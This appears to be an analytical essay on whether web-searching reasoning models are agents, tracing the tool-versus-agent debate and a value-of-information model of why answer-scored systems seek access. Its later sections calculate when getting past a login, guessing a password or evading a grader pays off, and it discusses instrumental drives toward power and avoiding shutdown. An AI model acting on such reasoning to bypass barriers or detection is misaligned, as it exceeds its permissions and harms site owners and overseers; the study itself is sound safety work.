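# Reasoning models that search the web and run code to answer a single question

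## What a reasoning model does when it researches an answer

A language model is a computer program that continues a text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate thinking before it answers. Since 2025, the leading reasoning models have also searched the web, opened pages and run code during that thinking. Several companies sell deep research products, which work on one question for minutes or longer and return a report with citations.

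A model can only produce text, so it needs other software to search the web or run code. It writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as a search query, the address of a page to fetch or a piece of code to run. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then continues with more thinking, another request or the answer. A run is everything the system does between receiving a question and delivering its answer, and it may go through this loop once or a hundred times.

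*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop as a policy π(aₜ | cₜ) that picks the next action based on the context. At step t, the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) contains every observation o the system has received and every action a it has taken. For answering questions, the set of actions A has three members: search for a Wikipedia entry, look up a string on the page, and finish with an answer. *ReAct* then enlarges A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought is a piece of text from L. It does not affect anything outside the system, so it produces no observation. It is only added to the context, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ), where it can influence later steps.

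In the record of a run, we can treat a search or page visit as an action, because something outside the model had to respond, and whatever the model wrote to itself in between as a thought. Oddly, the scheme also lists giving the answer as an action, alongside searching.

### One question, three systems

OpenAI (2025) announced its reasoning model o3 with the example of a person who asks how California's energy use this summer will compare with last year's.

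A model that answers from memory has only what its training text contained. If a question asks for a figure from after that text ends, the model can either admit that it doesn't have one or produce a plausible number. Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from a model that reasoned without looking anything up, on questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages. They attributed 56% of them to invented facts or invented reasoning. When the same model could consult Wikipedia, that share fell to zero in a sample of the same size. In 23% of these failures the search returned nothing useful, and in 47% the reasoning went wrong, frequently because the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

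A system that searches once passes the user's question to a search engine and summarises the top results. OpenAI called this non-reasoning web search in developer documentation from October 2026, and said it involves no internal planning. Researchers call the wider family retrieval-augmented generation. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), classes the standard form of retrieval-augmented generation as a fixed workflow with a single step of reasoning. Such a system will answer the California question well if a newspaper has already made the comparison. If the top results all concern last summer, it has no step for checking for this and searching again.

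A research agent is a reasoning model that chooses its own sequence of searches, page visits and computations during a run. According to OpenAI, o3 can look for public utility data, write Python code to build a forecast, draw a graph and explain the main factors behind the forecast. It can also search again if the first results fall short.

These systems are therefore easier to tell apart by how the next step is chosen than by web access, which two of the three have. In the single-search system, a programmer fixed the next step in advance, whereas in a research agent the model picks it after reading what the last step returned.

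### Nineteen requests for one question

OpenAI published part of such a run in *Introducing deep research* (2025), when it launched its deep research product on 2 February 2025. The question comes from GAIA, a public benchmark of real-world questions that call for browsing and other tools. One article in the 2012 conference proceedings in *Scientific Reports*, a journal from the publisher of *Nature*, does not mention plasmons (ripples of electrons in a metal) or plasmonics, and the user wants to know which nano-compound it studies.

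The published part contains 21 short summaries of thoughts, nine markers for searches and ten for opened pages. OpenAI withheld the rest of the run, and the answer, to protect the benchmark. In the table below, the middle column shows the model's thinking and the right-hand column shows what it sent to other computers.

| Thoughts | What the model wrote to itself, in summary | Requests that followed |
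| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Takes the question apart and settles on a query about nanoparticles in *Scientific Reports* in 2012 | 1 search |
| 3–4 | Considers the journal's search filters and an article on carbon nanoparticles in food caramels, then finds a conference paper on plasmonic crystals | 1 page |
| 5 | Suspects that something has blocked a page | 1 page |
| 6 | Considers a cached copy, or a search for specific phrases | 1 search |
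| 7 | Counts four conference papers from 2012 and rules out those that mention plasmonics | 1 page |
| 8–10 | Returns to the idea of cached copies; connects the papers to the 2012 spring meeting of the European Materials Research Society | 3 searches |
| 11–17 | Examines a likely collection page with four articles and a laboratory's news archive; suspects another access problem | 7 pages |
| 18–21 | Rewrites the query around particular sites and titles; tries an article on graphene | 4 searches |

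By the fifth thought, a page had evidently not come back as expected. The summary gives the cause as either an "outdated agent type" (presumably the label by which a browser identifies itself to a website) or an inadvertent block. The system requested a page again, considered a cached copy (one stored by another service), and then went back to searching. The user's question had nothing to do with blocks or caches, but by this point getting hold of a page had become a problem to solve in its own right. A person looking for the article would probably have done much the same, so this is no cause for alarm.

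The search narrows unevenly. The model drops the plasmonic titles early and is down to four papers by the seventh thought, but in the last published summary it is still reviewing graphene, catalysis, energy materials, nanomedicine and sensors.

In this record, the count of requests is more reliable than any account of why the model made them. OpenAI chose the example, and the thoughts are summaries of what the model wrote. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the kind of output that developers can request, which has a short paragraph under a heading such as "Explaining the blue sky", followed by the answer, and leaves out the underlying thinking. "Suspects a block" is therefore a paraphrase of a summary. The action marks give the kind of request but omit the query or the address.

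A model can take an action without reaching someone else's computer. A page request ordinarily goes to the publisher's server, but OpenAI now lets developers turn off live access so that the search tool uses only cached or indexed results. A run can then read about a website without visiting it. A calculation in Python also counts as an action under the ReAct rule, because the model has to wait for the result, but it need not involve any machine other than the provider's.

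### From WebGPT to o3

Most parts of this process existed by December 2021. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a text-only browser. At each turn the model received a written summary, which included the question and the visible part of the current page, and had to issue one command. It could search Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage as a reference, or stop and answer. In the main evaluations it could take up to 100 of these actions. The summary was its only record of earlier steps.

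Nakano and colleagues, whose WebGPT was one of the first systems to answer questions by browsing, also considered that a model with live access might change the web. If it could use online forms, they wrote, it could edit Wikipedia to construct a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. They judged this risk very low for WebGPT, mostly because its browser allowed only Bing queries and existing links, and also because the model seemed far from capable of getting round that restriction. For more capable models, they wanted stronger proof that web access was safe, even during training.

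ReAct, published in October 2022, put written thoughts between the model's actions, and its main experiments used no special training. Yao and colleagues showed Google's PaLM-540B a few worked examples (six for questions that spanned several Wikipedia articles), and the model continued the pattern of thought, action and observation. These runs were very short by present standards. The researchers capped them at seven steps for the multi-article questions because they found that more steps did not help, and on that test ReAct scored slightly below reasoning alone.

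Consumer products took another two years. Google announced Deep Research, a feature of its Gemini assistant, on 11 December 2024 (Android Authority, 2024). Deep Research drew up a research plan, carried it out on the web and wrote a report. According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research*, the model reasons at each step about what it has found to decide what to do next, and starts the report once it determines that it has enough information. The product first ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google later moved it to models that think at length before each step.

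OpenAI's deep research followed in February 2025. It ran on a version of o3 that the company had trained on browsing tasks and not yet made generally available. OpenAI said a run took 5 to 30 minutes, during which the user could leave and wait for a notification. On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o3 itself and a smaller model, o4-mini. These were its first reasoning models that could combine every tool in ChatGPT, typically in under a minute. In a safety document published the same day, OpenAI (2025) explained that the models use tools within their chains of thought, for example to search the web or analyse data in Python. An ordinary question to ChatGPT could now start a chain of searches without a separate research product.

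### The products in late 2026

In its developer documentation of late November 2026, OpenAI recommends a reasoning model such as GPT-6.2 Astra for any question that needs several sources, because the model can refine its searches as it reads the results. By default, the model can also answer without searching. Each call returns a record labeled as a search, the opening of a page, or a search within a page. Developers can also get the full list of web addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations in the answer.

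In ChatGPT, deep research now begins by proposing a plan that the user can edit. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that the user can then follow the run, interrupt it, and change which sources it may use. Deep research can draw on uploaded files and connected apps as well as the public web, but it has read-only access to the apps, according to OpenAI's user guide *Deep research*. Google's product can read a user's Gmail, Drive and Chat if the user allows it, and it keeps working after the user turns off the computer.

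Both companies also offer systems that do much more than answer questions, and the two kinds of product have become hard to tell apart. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for 25 August 2026 announced that ChatGPT Work, a mode for handing over whole tasks, can complete them on some websites where the user has an account. It can also start work by itself when, for example, a new email arrives. Few people would call that question answering, but a run that only reads and calculates, then ends in a report, is harder to classify.

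### The question

OpenAI introduced deep research as an "agent", and Google presents its own version as a step beyond "simple question-answering", but this marketing language is weak evidence of whether either system is an agent. Here, an agent is a system that selects actions for their expected contribution to a goal. A question-answering system may receive one question, have no instruction to change anything in the world, and be intended to output only an answer. It may still choose dozens of searches, page visits and computations for itself, some of which reach computers whose owners did not request them. Is such a system still doing non-agentic question answering, or has it become an agent whose goal is an answer?

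Someone who thinks a reasoning model is still just answering when it chooses its own searches needs to argue one of two things. Either picking a search because it will probably help is not selecting an action for a goal, or it is, but this doesn't matter as long as the goal is only an answer. Someone who thinks the model has become an agent needs to identify something that comes with choosing the steps and is absent when a model answers from memory. Candidates include attempts to reach a page that would not load, and side effects, meaning changes outside the system other than the delivery of the answer.

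## The argument over whether an answering system that acts is still a tool

People argued about whether a question-answering machine is an agent well before these machines could open web pages. Much of the argument goes back to May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the risks of advanced AI, for planning around agents and neglecting tools.

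### Karnofsky's two steps

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a repost of that part of his critique, he describes how the program scores several routes on distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from such a program, because it does not maximise anything that depends on what the driver does next.

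Karnofsky described the difference between tools and agents as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action A would most increase some quantity P, given a data set D. A tool then displays A with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries out A. Most software keeps the calculation separate from the step that follows, so he expected that programmers could usually choose to have the result displayed instead of acted on. Even Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could simply list its top candidate answers with their scores.

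Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI whose only action in the world is to answer questions. He read the paper as assuming an agent with drives of its own, which people have locked in a box. His tool would have no drives, so it would not need a box.

Karnofsky gave the most exact version of his idea a year earlier, in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and donor to the Institute. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains the emails and notes of a call. Karnofsky wrote out his tool as a few lines of code. One function turns the user's request into a measure of what the user wants. A loop then predicts the outcome of every possible action from the data and keeps the action with the best outcome so far. The last line reports the best action. Karnofsky specified that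 the data and the list of possible actions are fixed.

That program predicts what would happen if somebody took each action, and it produces its report before anyone has taken any of them.

### When the calculation itself takes actions

This program can answer the question about California's energy use as described only if this summer's figures are already in its data, because it has no code to fetch them. A research agent can fetch missing figures through its loop of tool calls. The agent adds each result oₜ to its data, so that Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ ∪ {oₜ}, and the model uses the larger set to choose its next request.

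A single turn of this loop matches Karnofsky's instructions for an agent, which are to work out a good action from the available data and then carry it out. A reasoning model doesn't score every possible request, but Karnofsky's description of an agent is also simplified. The whole run ends as his tool does, by displaying an answer that the user can ignore. Under his two-step scheme, the system is therefore an agent if we look at a single turn and a tool if we look at the whole run.

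The word "action" is ambiguous here. It can mean something the user does with the answer, such as driving a route, or something the system does to find the answer, such as opening a page. Karnofsky's display step leaves the driving to the user but doesn't restrict the system from opening pages, because his program never needed to open any.

Karnofsky replied to a version of this objection under the heading "Dangerous data collection". He wrote that a tool takes its data set as given, though it might also have a small, safe set of simple actions for collecting more, such as using Google's programming interface. It would explain what other data should be collected and why, and leave the collecting to people. He added that developers could drop some of these human checks once experience in a particular domain had shown that the system's proposals worked as intended.

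This answer is better than his critics usually allow, and it describes WebGPT, with its short menu of commands, quite well. It is weaker for systems that can do more. A model that can write any Python program and request any address has two simple actions, but it can combine them into an enormous number of things that nobody has reviewed. Asking a person to approve each action is unattractive too, since the published part of the plasmon run alone would have needed nineteen approvals. ChatGPT lets users edit its research plan, which lets them check the general direction but leaves the individual requests to the model.

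People at the Institute had told Karnofsky that any powerful system for answering questions would contain parts that try to maximise something. He told Tallinn that this argument had never made sense to him, except perhaps for programs designed to rewrite their own code or collect their own data. A research agent collects its own data, so it falls under the exception, and its defenders can't use his 2012 argument as it stands.

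Tallinn had raised the same issue. As a test, he suggested that anyone with a supposedly safe oracle ask it something extremely hard, such as whether a given program will ever halt, and explain what guarantees that the computation has no harmful side effects. Karnofsky answered that a computer comparing several actions must be able to estimate their consequences without performing them, as people do. That is right about prediction from fixed data, but a system that requests a web page to find out what is on it has already acted.

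### Yudkowsky and Bostrom on the goals inside an answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that a question-answering machine needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan what to learn, choose a method, and pick one of the possible answers. He thought people overlook this because their own goals are so familiar. If someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you wanted to answer, even if you didn't notice wanting anything. You turned your head to look at a watch that you had bought for the purpose. In a machine, he argued, the goal of answering would lead to subgoals, such as acquiring the necessary information.

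Karnofsky found this vague. Ordinary software, such as a route planner, searches through huge numbers of possibilities, and no one thinks it has desires. I think neither side won the argument about systems that answer from memory, because neither had a way to check what went on inside them.

A research agent's subgoals can be read in its recorded reasoning. For example, when a page failed to load in the plasmon run, the agent's next thoughts were about how to get it.

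In his reply to Karnofsky later in 2012, Yudkowsky criticized both steps of the scheme. He argued that the display step hides a choice, because the system has to select one explanation out of many by some standard. If the standard is how much the user likes the result, the system can select a pleasing falsehood. If it is the accuracy of the forecast, the system may do well by giving forecasts that come true because people believe them.

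Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to challenge the calculation step. Mathematicians took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. To do this, they did research, wrote code and ran it on a cluster of computers. He argued that a machine that gave better answers than people would have to do such things too, so its "calculation" would be a research project. Reasoning models now write and run programs in the middle of an answer, which supports him on this narrow point. He concluded only that somebody still had to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a specification, not that a safe tool was impossible.

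In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several types of AI system. As Katja Grace explains in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading group guide, his "oracle" only answers questions, while a "genie" carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A "sovereign" pursues long-range objectives by itself. Bostrom allowed that an oracle might be a tool without goals or an agent that can act only through its answers. A deep research product doesn't fit neatly into these categories. It answers questions as an oracle does, but "find this out" is also a high-level command, and the product carries it out and then waits, so one could call it a genie limited to that type of command.

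Bostrom worried about tool software that is given a standard for success and has to find its own way to meet it. In passages quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he suggests that such software may start to manage its own search, deciding where to look first, which data to gather and how to use its computing resources. It then begins to resemble an agent. A sufficiently capable version might find a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt it. Looking for a cached copy of a journal article is far less drastic, but it comes from the same mechanism, in which a standard for success and some freedom over the search together produce steps that nobody asked for.

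Grace proposed separating how far a system acts on preferences from how much say people have while it works, which Bostrom's categories combine. This allows for what she called autonomous tools, such as an AI that continually reads scientific papers and writes good science books without trying to become more efficient or bring about any particular outcome. This is probably the most favourable description of a research agent from before such agents existed, but its accuracy depends on what the system does when the papers are hard to get.

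### Gwern's superset argument

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that tools will lose to agents even at answering questions. One reason is that human review slows tools down. If review takes half the time of every decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the pace. His more original argument is that a system gets better at inference when it controls what it reads, computes and queries.

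Suppose a system has to find the point on a line where labels switch from "no" to "yes", and it can check the label of one point at a time. If someone else draws the points at random, the number of labels it needs grows roughly as 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error. If the system picks the points, it can halve the remaining interval each time, so the number grows only as log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly 1,000 labels against 10. Gwern takes these rates from Settles's 2010 survey of what machines gain by choosing their own data. Clinical trials offer a similar gain, since researchers who check results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need.

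Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of an AI system. A neural network does better if it can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, when to consult an external memory or database, and which examples to train on. He calls all of these choices actions. That definition works for an argument about performance, but it is too broad to distinguish research agents from other systems, because a model that answers from memory also concentrates on some words more than others, without contacting any outside computer.

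Gwern also doubts that Google Maps is a clear example of a tool. Google earns money when people use it and, he assumes, constantly tests variations on them. Drivers follow the routes, which changes the traffic, and Google collects data on the new traffic. He calls this arrangement a "secret agent". But that loop involves a company and millions of drivers over months, and a single request for directions contains none of it. Whether Google Maps is an agent therefore depends on how much of Google's operation one counts as part of it.

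His shortest argument, which he labels a trivial proof, is that an agent can always choose not to act and so behave like a tool. The agent therefore has all of the tool's options and some others. Its best possible score for answers is at least as high as the tool's, and higher where actions help.

This is mathematically correct, but it only compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers can't train either. Gwern acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploring. ReAct could in principle have ignored Wikipedia whenever its memory was more reliable, yet it scored slightly worse than reasoning alone on multi-article questions, which shows how the assumption of an optimal agent can fail.

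Extra options also have a downside unless the system can tell which ones to ignore. A web page may be wrong, or its author may have written it to mislead machines, and a tool that never opens the page avoids both risks.

The score S counts good answers but ignores any effects on other people's computers, so a system can score higher on S and still be worse to have built. A tool can also reach all the same pages as an agent if it lists the pages it needs and a patient human assistant fetches them. The superset argument is much weaker against a tool with such an assistant, which leaves Gwern with his point about speed. Speed may well be enough to decide what companies build, but being slower doesn't make the tool and assistant together any less intelligent.

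### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed proposal on the other side, a system called Scientist AI that is meant to start without agency and stay that way. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available observations. Its inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. It keeps no memory between queries and has no lasting goals.

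The system is meant to be safe because it has no choice about what to answer. Given the world model, each query has exactly one correct probability, so the ideal system can't pick an answer for its effect on people. For predictions that might influence events, such as election forecasts, the system can predict what would happen if it didn't exist. Bengio and colleagues accept that a real neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and much of their research plan deals with the resulting errors.

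The Scientist AI proposal divides agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. On this account, loss of human control requires all three, and removing any one would deal with most of the risk. Scientist AI drops goal-directedness and restricts affordances to reporting probabilities.

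A research agent has all three to some extent. It can search, open pages and run code, and Bengio and colleagues note that internet access greatly widens what an AI can influence. They hold that a model trained only to predict human text has no goals, but that the later training that turns it into an assistant typically gives it some.

They also explain how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent, perhaps by accident. A program repeatedly prompts it for what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the suggestion, and feeds back the result. Tallinn made the same point to Karnofsky in 2011, warning that a trivial "master" program could turn a harmless oracle into a powerful optimiser. If the repeated prompt is "what would a good researcher look up next?", this is the tool-call loop. So a model can be non-agentic while the system around it is an agent, and claims about one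 don't carry over to the other.

Scientist AI shows that a machine can help with research without carrying it out. Bengio and colleagues expect its probabilities to be useful for designing experiments, which people could then run. As in Karnofsky's earlier proposal, the machine would identify what is worth investigating and leave the investigation to someone else, but Scientist AI has much more theory behind it.

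### The case that reading is not acting

A defender of research agents can concede most of this and still argue that it doesn't matter. Harm requires a change in the world, and a run that reads forty pages changes little beyond the server logs. A person then reads the report and decides what to do. Choosing what to read changes only the information the system has, and we don't think a student becomes more dangerous by choosing her own library books. A system asked whether California used more electricity this summer has no stake in the answer, so it has no reason to try to influence it. A developer who is still worried can restrict the system to cached pages, give it read-only access to files, and run its code on an isolated machine.

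This is surely right about the consequences of the great majority of runs. Bengio and colleagues also lend it some support by arguing that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting. But their Scientist AI understands from data it already has, so the defence needs a stronger argument than theirs.

Running code goes beyond reading, and even on the web, reading and writing aren't always separate. Opening an address can confirm a subscription or cancel a booking if the site's owner built it that way. The server also receives whatever information the address contains, which may include private details if the model composed the address from a user's private file.

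The claim that the run has no stake in the world is also only half true. How much electricity California uses may make no difference to the run, but whether the page with the figures loads does. A system that selects steps for their contribution to an answer does better when it has access. If access depends on a login, a limit on requests or a person's permission, these become obstacles to a good answer. The defence is strongest when it rests on the cached pages and the isolated machine, but it is then a claim about those barriers and holds only as long as they work.

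### What the academic definitions pick out

Under the classical definition, from economics and decision theory, a rational agent acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and chose whatever it expected to best satisfy those preferences. Almost everything is an agent by this definition because, as Karnofsky had already noted, one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps.

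*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) gives a more precise definition of agents, roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A falling stone is not an agent, because it would fall just the same if falling had other results. To apply the definition to a research agent, imagine that cached copies of articles suddenly contained only advertisements. If the system stopped requesting them, it had been requesting them for the text. This can be tested by experiment, which is a great advantage over asking what a system "wants".

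However, whether a system looks like an agent can depend on how long it is observed, and this is also true of Google Maps. A model might keep requesting useless cached copies throughout a run and stop only after its developer retrains it. It appears to repeat a fixed behavior during that run, but it looks like an agent when the retraining is included.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four features that make a system more agentic: how well it can reach a goal without being told how, how directly it affects the world without a person in between, how much its design or training aims at a particular objective, and how much its decisions depend on one another over time. A research agent scores high on the first feature, since the user supplies only a question. Its decisions also build on one another, though usually for minutes rather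 than months. Its effects are only partly direct, because it interacts with websites on its own but a person decides how to use its report.

No definition here makes the final output decisive. An agent could produce nothing but text, and a simple script can move money.

### Five tests and a parking permit

These arguments yield five tests. The first is based on the type of output, as is the definition of an oracle. The second is whether the system has side effects. The third is who chooses the steps, which is what separates a research agent from a fixed workflow. The fourth is the adaptation test from Kenton and colleagues. The fifth is whether any goal outlasts the run, since Bengio and colleagues hold that pursuing a goal requires some persistent state to keep track of it.

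Suppose someone asks a research agent what a resident's parking permit would cost for her car. The price depends on her address and the model of the car, and the council's website gives it only through a form. The agent fills in both, presses the button, and reports the price. The form might be a calculator that stores nothing, or pressing the button might open an application and leave a clerk with a half-finished file in her name.

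| Test | The form is a calculator | The form opens an application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of output | An answer | An answer |
| Side effects | A line in a server log | A new file at the council |
| Who chose to use the form | The model | The model |
| Would it skip the form if the price were on an ordinary page? | If so, it acts for a goal | If so, it acts for a goal |
| Does a goal outlast the run? | No | No |

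In both versions, the system is answering a question if we judge it by its output, and it is an agent if we judge it by who chose the steps. If she had told it to use the form, it would no longer count as an agent by the second criterion, even though the council's computer would have received the same data.

The test for lasting goals mostly favours the tool view. During the run, the question stays in the model's context and guides every step, so the system isn't stateless the way Scientist AI would be. Afterwards the question is gone unless the product stores it, but the habits the model learned in training remain and will shape the next run.

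Side effects need a threshold because every computer has some. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that even a spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on things outside the room, so no machine could meet a requirement to have no effect at all. A workable threshold might be a change that somebody else would have to undo. Submitting the application crosses that threshold, while using the calculator does not. Yet the model made the same choice for the same reason in both cases, and it could not have told the two forms apart if the page didn't explain what the button does.

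## Why being scored on answers gives a system reason to seek information and access

The research agent in the parking example pressed a button because the price was behind it. Decision theorists have a measure of how much such a step is worth. Suppose a system gets a score S for its answer. It can answer now, or it can first make an observation, such as reading a page, and then answer. The value of information is the difference between the two expected scores:

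V = 𝔼ₑ[ maxₐ 𝔼(S | a, e) ] − maxₐ 𝔼(S | a)

Here a stands for a possible answer and e for a possible result of the observation. The first term is the expected score if the system picks the best answer after seeing the result, averaged over the possible results. The second term is the expected score of the answer that looks best now. A page has value in this sense only if reading it might change the answer.

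### Two sources and a price per call

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the system gives A a 60% chance of being right. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If the system answers now, it chooses A, and its expected score is 0.60.

The system could instead consult a source that is right 90% of the time. There is a 58% chance that the source names A, which would then be 93% likely to be correct. If it names B, B is 86% likely to be correct. The system should follow the source in both cases, which gives it an expected score of 0.90, a gain of 0.30 from consulting the source.

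A second source of the same quality, with independent errors, raises the expected score only to 0.918. If the first source named A, the second can't change the answer, because if it names B, the two sources cancel out and the system keeps its original preference for A. The second source matters only when the first named B and the second names A.

Each call also takes time and computing power. The table subtracts a cost per call from the expected score.

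| Plan | No cost | 0.02 per call | 0.01 per call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer now | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| One call | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.890 |
| Two calls, whatever the first source says | 0.918 | 0.878 | 0.898 |
| A second call only if the first source names B | 0.918 | 0.890 | 0.904 |

A system that has to fix the number of calls in advance will make one call if the penalty per call is 0.02 and two if it is 0.01. A research agent reads each result before choosing the next step, so it can use the plan in the last row. A second call is worth 0.043, more than either penalty, if the first source names B, and nothing if it names A.

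These plans assume only two sources. A third would raise the expected score to 0.972, a bigger gain than the second brought, because it can break a tie. A system that considers only the next call can therefore stop too early.

### Good's theorem and its conditions

None of these sources had a negative value before accounting for the resources needed to use it. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved the general result that evidence never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected score if obtaining it uses no resources. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

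The example shows why the theorem holds. A system that always answers A earns 0.54 from cases where the source would name A and 0.06 from cases where it would name B. If the system looks first, it keeps the 0.54 and can raise the 0.06 to 0.36 by switching to B in the other cases. It can always keep its old answer, so looking can't make it worse off on average. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the general form of the proof, which is that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

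The proof holds only if the evidence is free, learning it does not change what any answer is worth, and the reasoner updates its probabilities correctly and then chooses the best option.

Schwarz argues that the theorem can fail even for ideal reasoners. In one of his examples, a person choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first find out who the novel's villain is. Knowing would spoil the novel, so it is rational not to look. According to Wheeler, the usual reply is that learning has a hidden downside in such cases, which here would be the lost suspense. Similarly, a student who looks up an answer in a closed-book exam can lose all the marks for it.

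For language models, the condition about correct updating is the most doubtful. Even when gathering evidence carries no penalty, it can lower the expected score of a system that doesn't know roughly how far to trust that evidence. Suppose a system would score 0.60 on average without a source, and believes the source is right 90% of the time when it is really no better than a coin toss. The system will follow the source, and its expected score will fall to 0.50.

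### A source behind a barrier

Now suppose the only source is behind a login page. Getting past the login would raise the expected score by 0.30. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and carries a penalty of c, its expected net gain is 0.30p − c. With a penalty of 0.02, an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is more than one in fifteen.

A refusal lowers that chance, but the system may be able to get the same text another way, such as through a cached copy, a different web address or a guessed password. In the formula, these are all the same kind of step, with different values of p and c.

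Getting past the login is worth much less if the system has already read an open source of the same quality. If the open source named A, the gain is zero. If it named B, the gain is 0.043, and an attempt needs a nearly even chance of success to be worthwhile. Putting the same information on an open page may therefore do more to stop a system from trying to get past a barrier than strengthening the barrier would.

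A score for correct answers doesn't depend on whether the system had permission for the steps it took. A developer can penalize forbidden steps, for example by giving a score of zero whenever a grader notices that the system broke in. In the example with one source, if a break-in always works and takes 0.02 off the score, it still raises the expected score unless the grader notices at least 31% of the time. The developer can instead remove forbidden steps from the system's options, so that their value doesn't matter. This was easy for Karnofsky's 2011 program, which had a fixed list of actions, but it is harder for a model that can write its own code.

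An authorised way to get access can also make a forbidden one unattractive. If the user would supply the login four times out of five, asking for it is worth 0.22 after deducting 0.02 for the attempt. A break-in that works half the time is worth 0.13 after the same deduction.

### From one question to many

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. His standard example is a robot built only to win at chess. More computing power would help it win, and so would money for chess books and tutors. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that such systems would be motivated to acquire information, including by trading, spying and breaking in.

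Omohundro also expected such systems to treat barriers as problems to solve. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, applies this to barriers that stop a system from changing its own code. The same reasoning extends to a login page if the system can see that getting past it would help.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Some of these subgoals would improve an agent's chances across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom found the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests a psychological urge. Filing a tax return helps people with many of their goals, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it.

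Bostrom makes a more cautious claim about information than Omohundro does. He expects agents to value many kinds of information, but says an agent with access to a reliable expert may need little knowledge of its own.

For research agents, the thesis applies more strongly to access than to any particular piece of information, because systems working on unrelated questions need different facts but much the same access. An article about plasmons helps with very few questions, while a login for the publisher's archive helps with thousands. So do a higher limit on requests and a browser that websites don't block.

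### What Turner's theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of this argument mathematically, using Markov decision processes, which model a world as a set of states with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function R gives each state a number. An optimal policy chooses the actions that collect the most reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

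They define the power of a state s as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an optimal policy can do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · 𝔼ᵣ[V*ᵣ(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the best total reward available from s. The formula subtracts the reward for s itself, which the system has already received, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. If the system can choose between two states and stay in the better one, the power is 2/3, the average value of the higher of two such numbers.

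The main theorems compare branches of such a world. Suppose the right branch contains a copy of everything in the left branch, plus more. For any reward function that makes going left better, swapping the rewards between the left branch and its copy gives one that makes going right better. Going right is therefore optimal for at least as many of these rearranged reward functions as going left. When only the long-run average reward counts, optimal policies also tend to avoid shutdown, because a system that is off can't reach any other state.

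These results support the claim about access better than the claim about information. The system in the main theorems always knows which state it is in and how the world works, so it has nothing to learn. An appendix considers a system more like a research agent, which is still exploring a world with five final states. At first it knows nothing and acts at random. Once it knows how to reach three of those states, it can pick the best of three, and later the best of five. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its power rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and then to 5/6, although the world hasn't changed.

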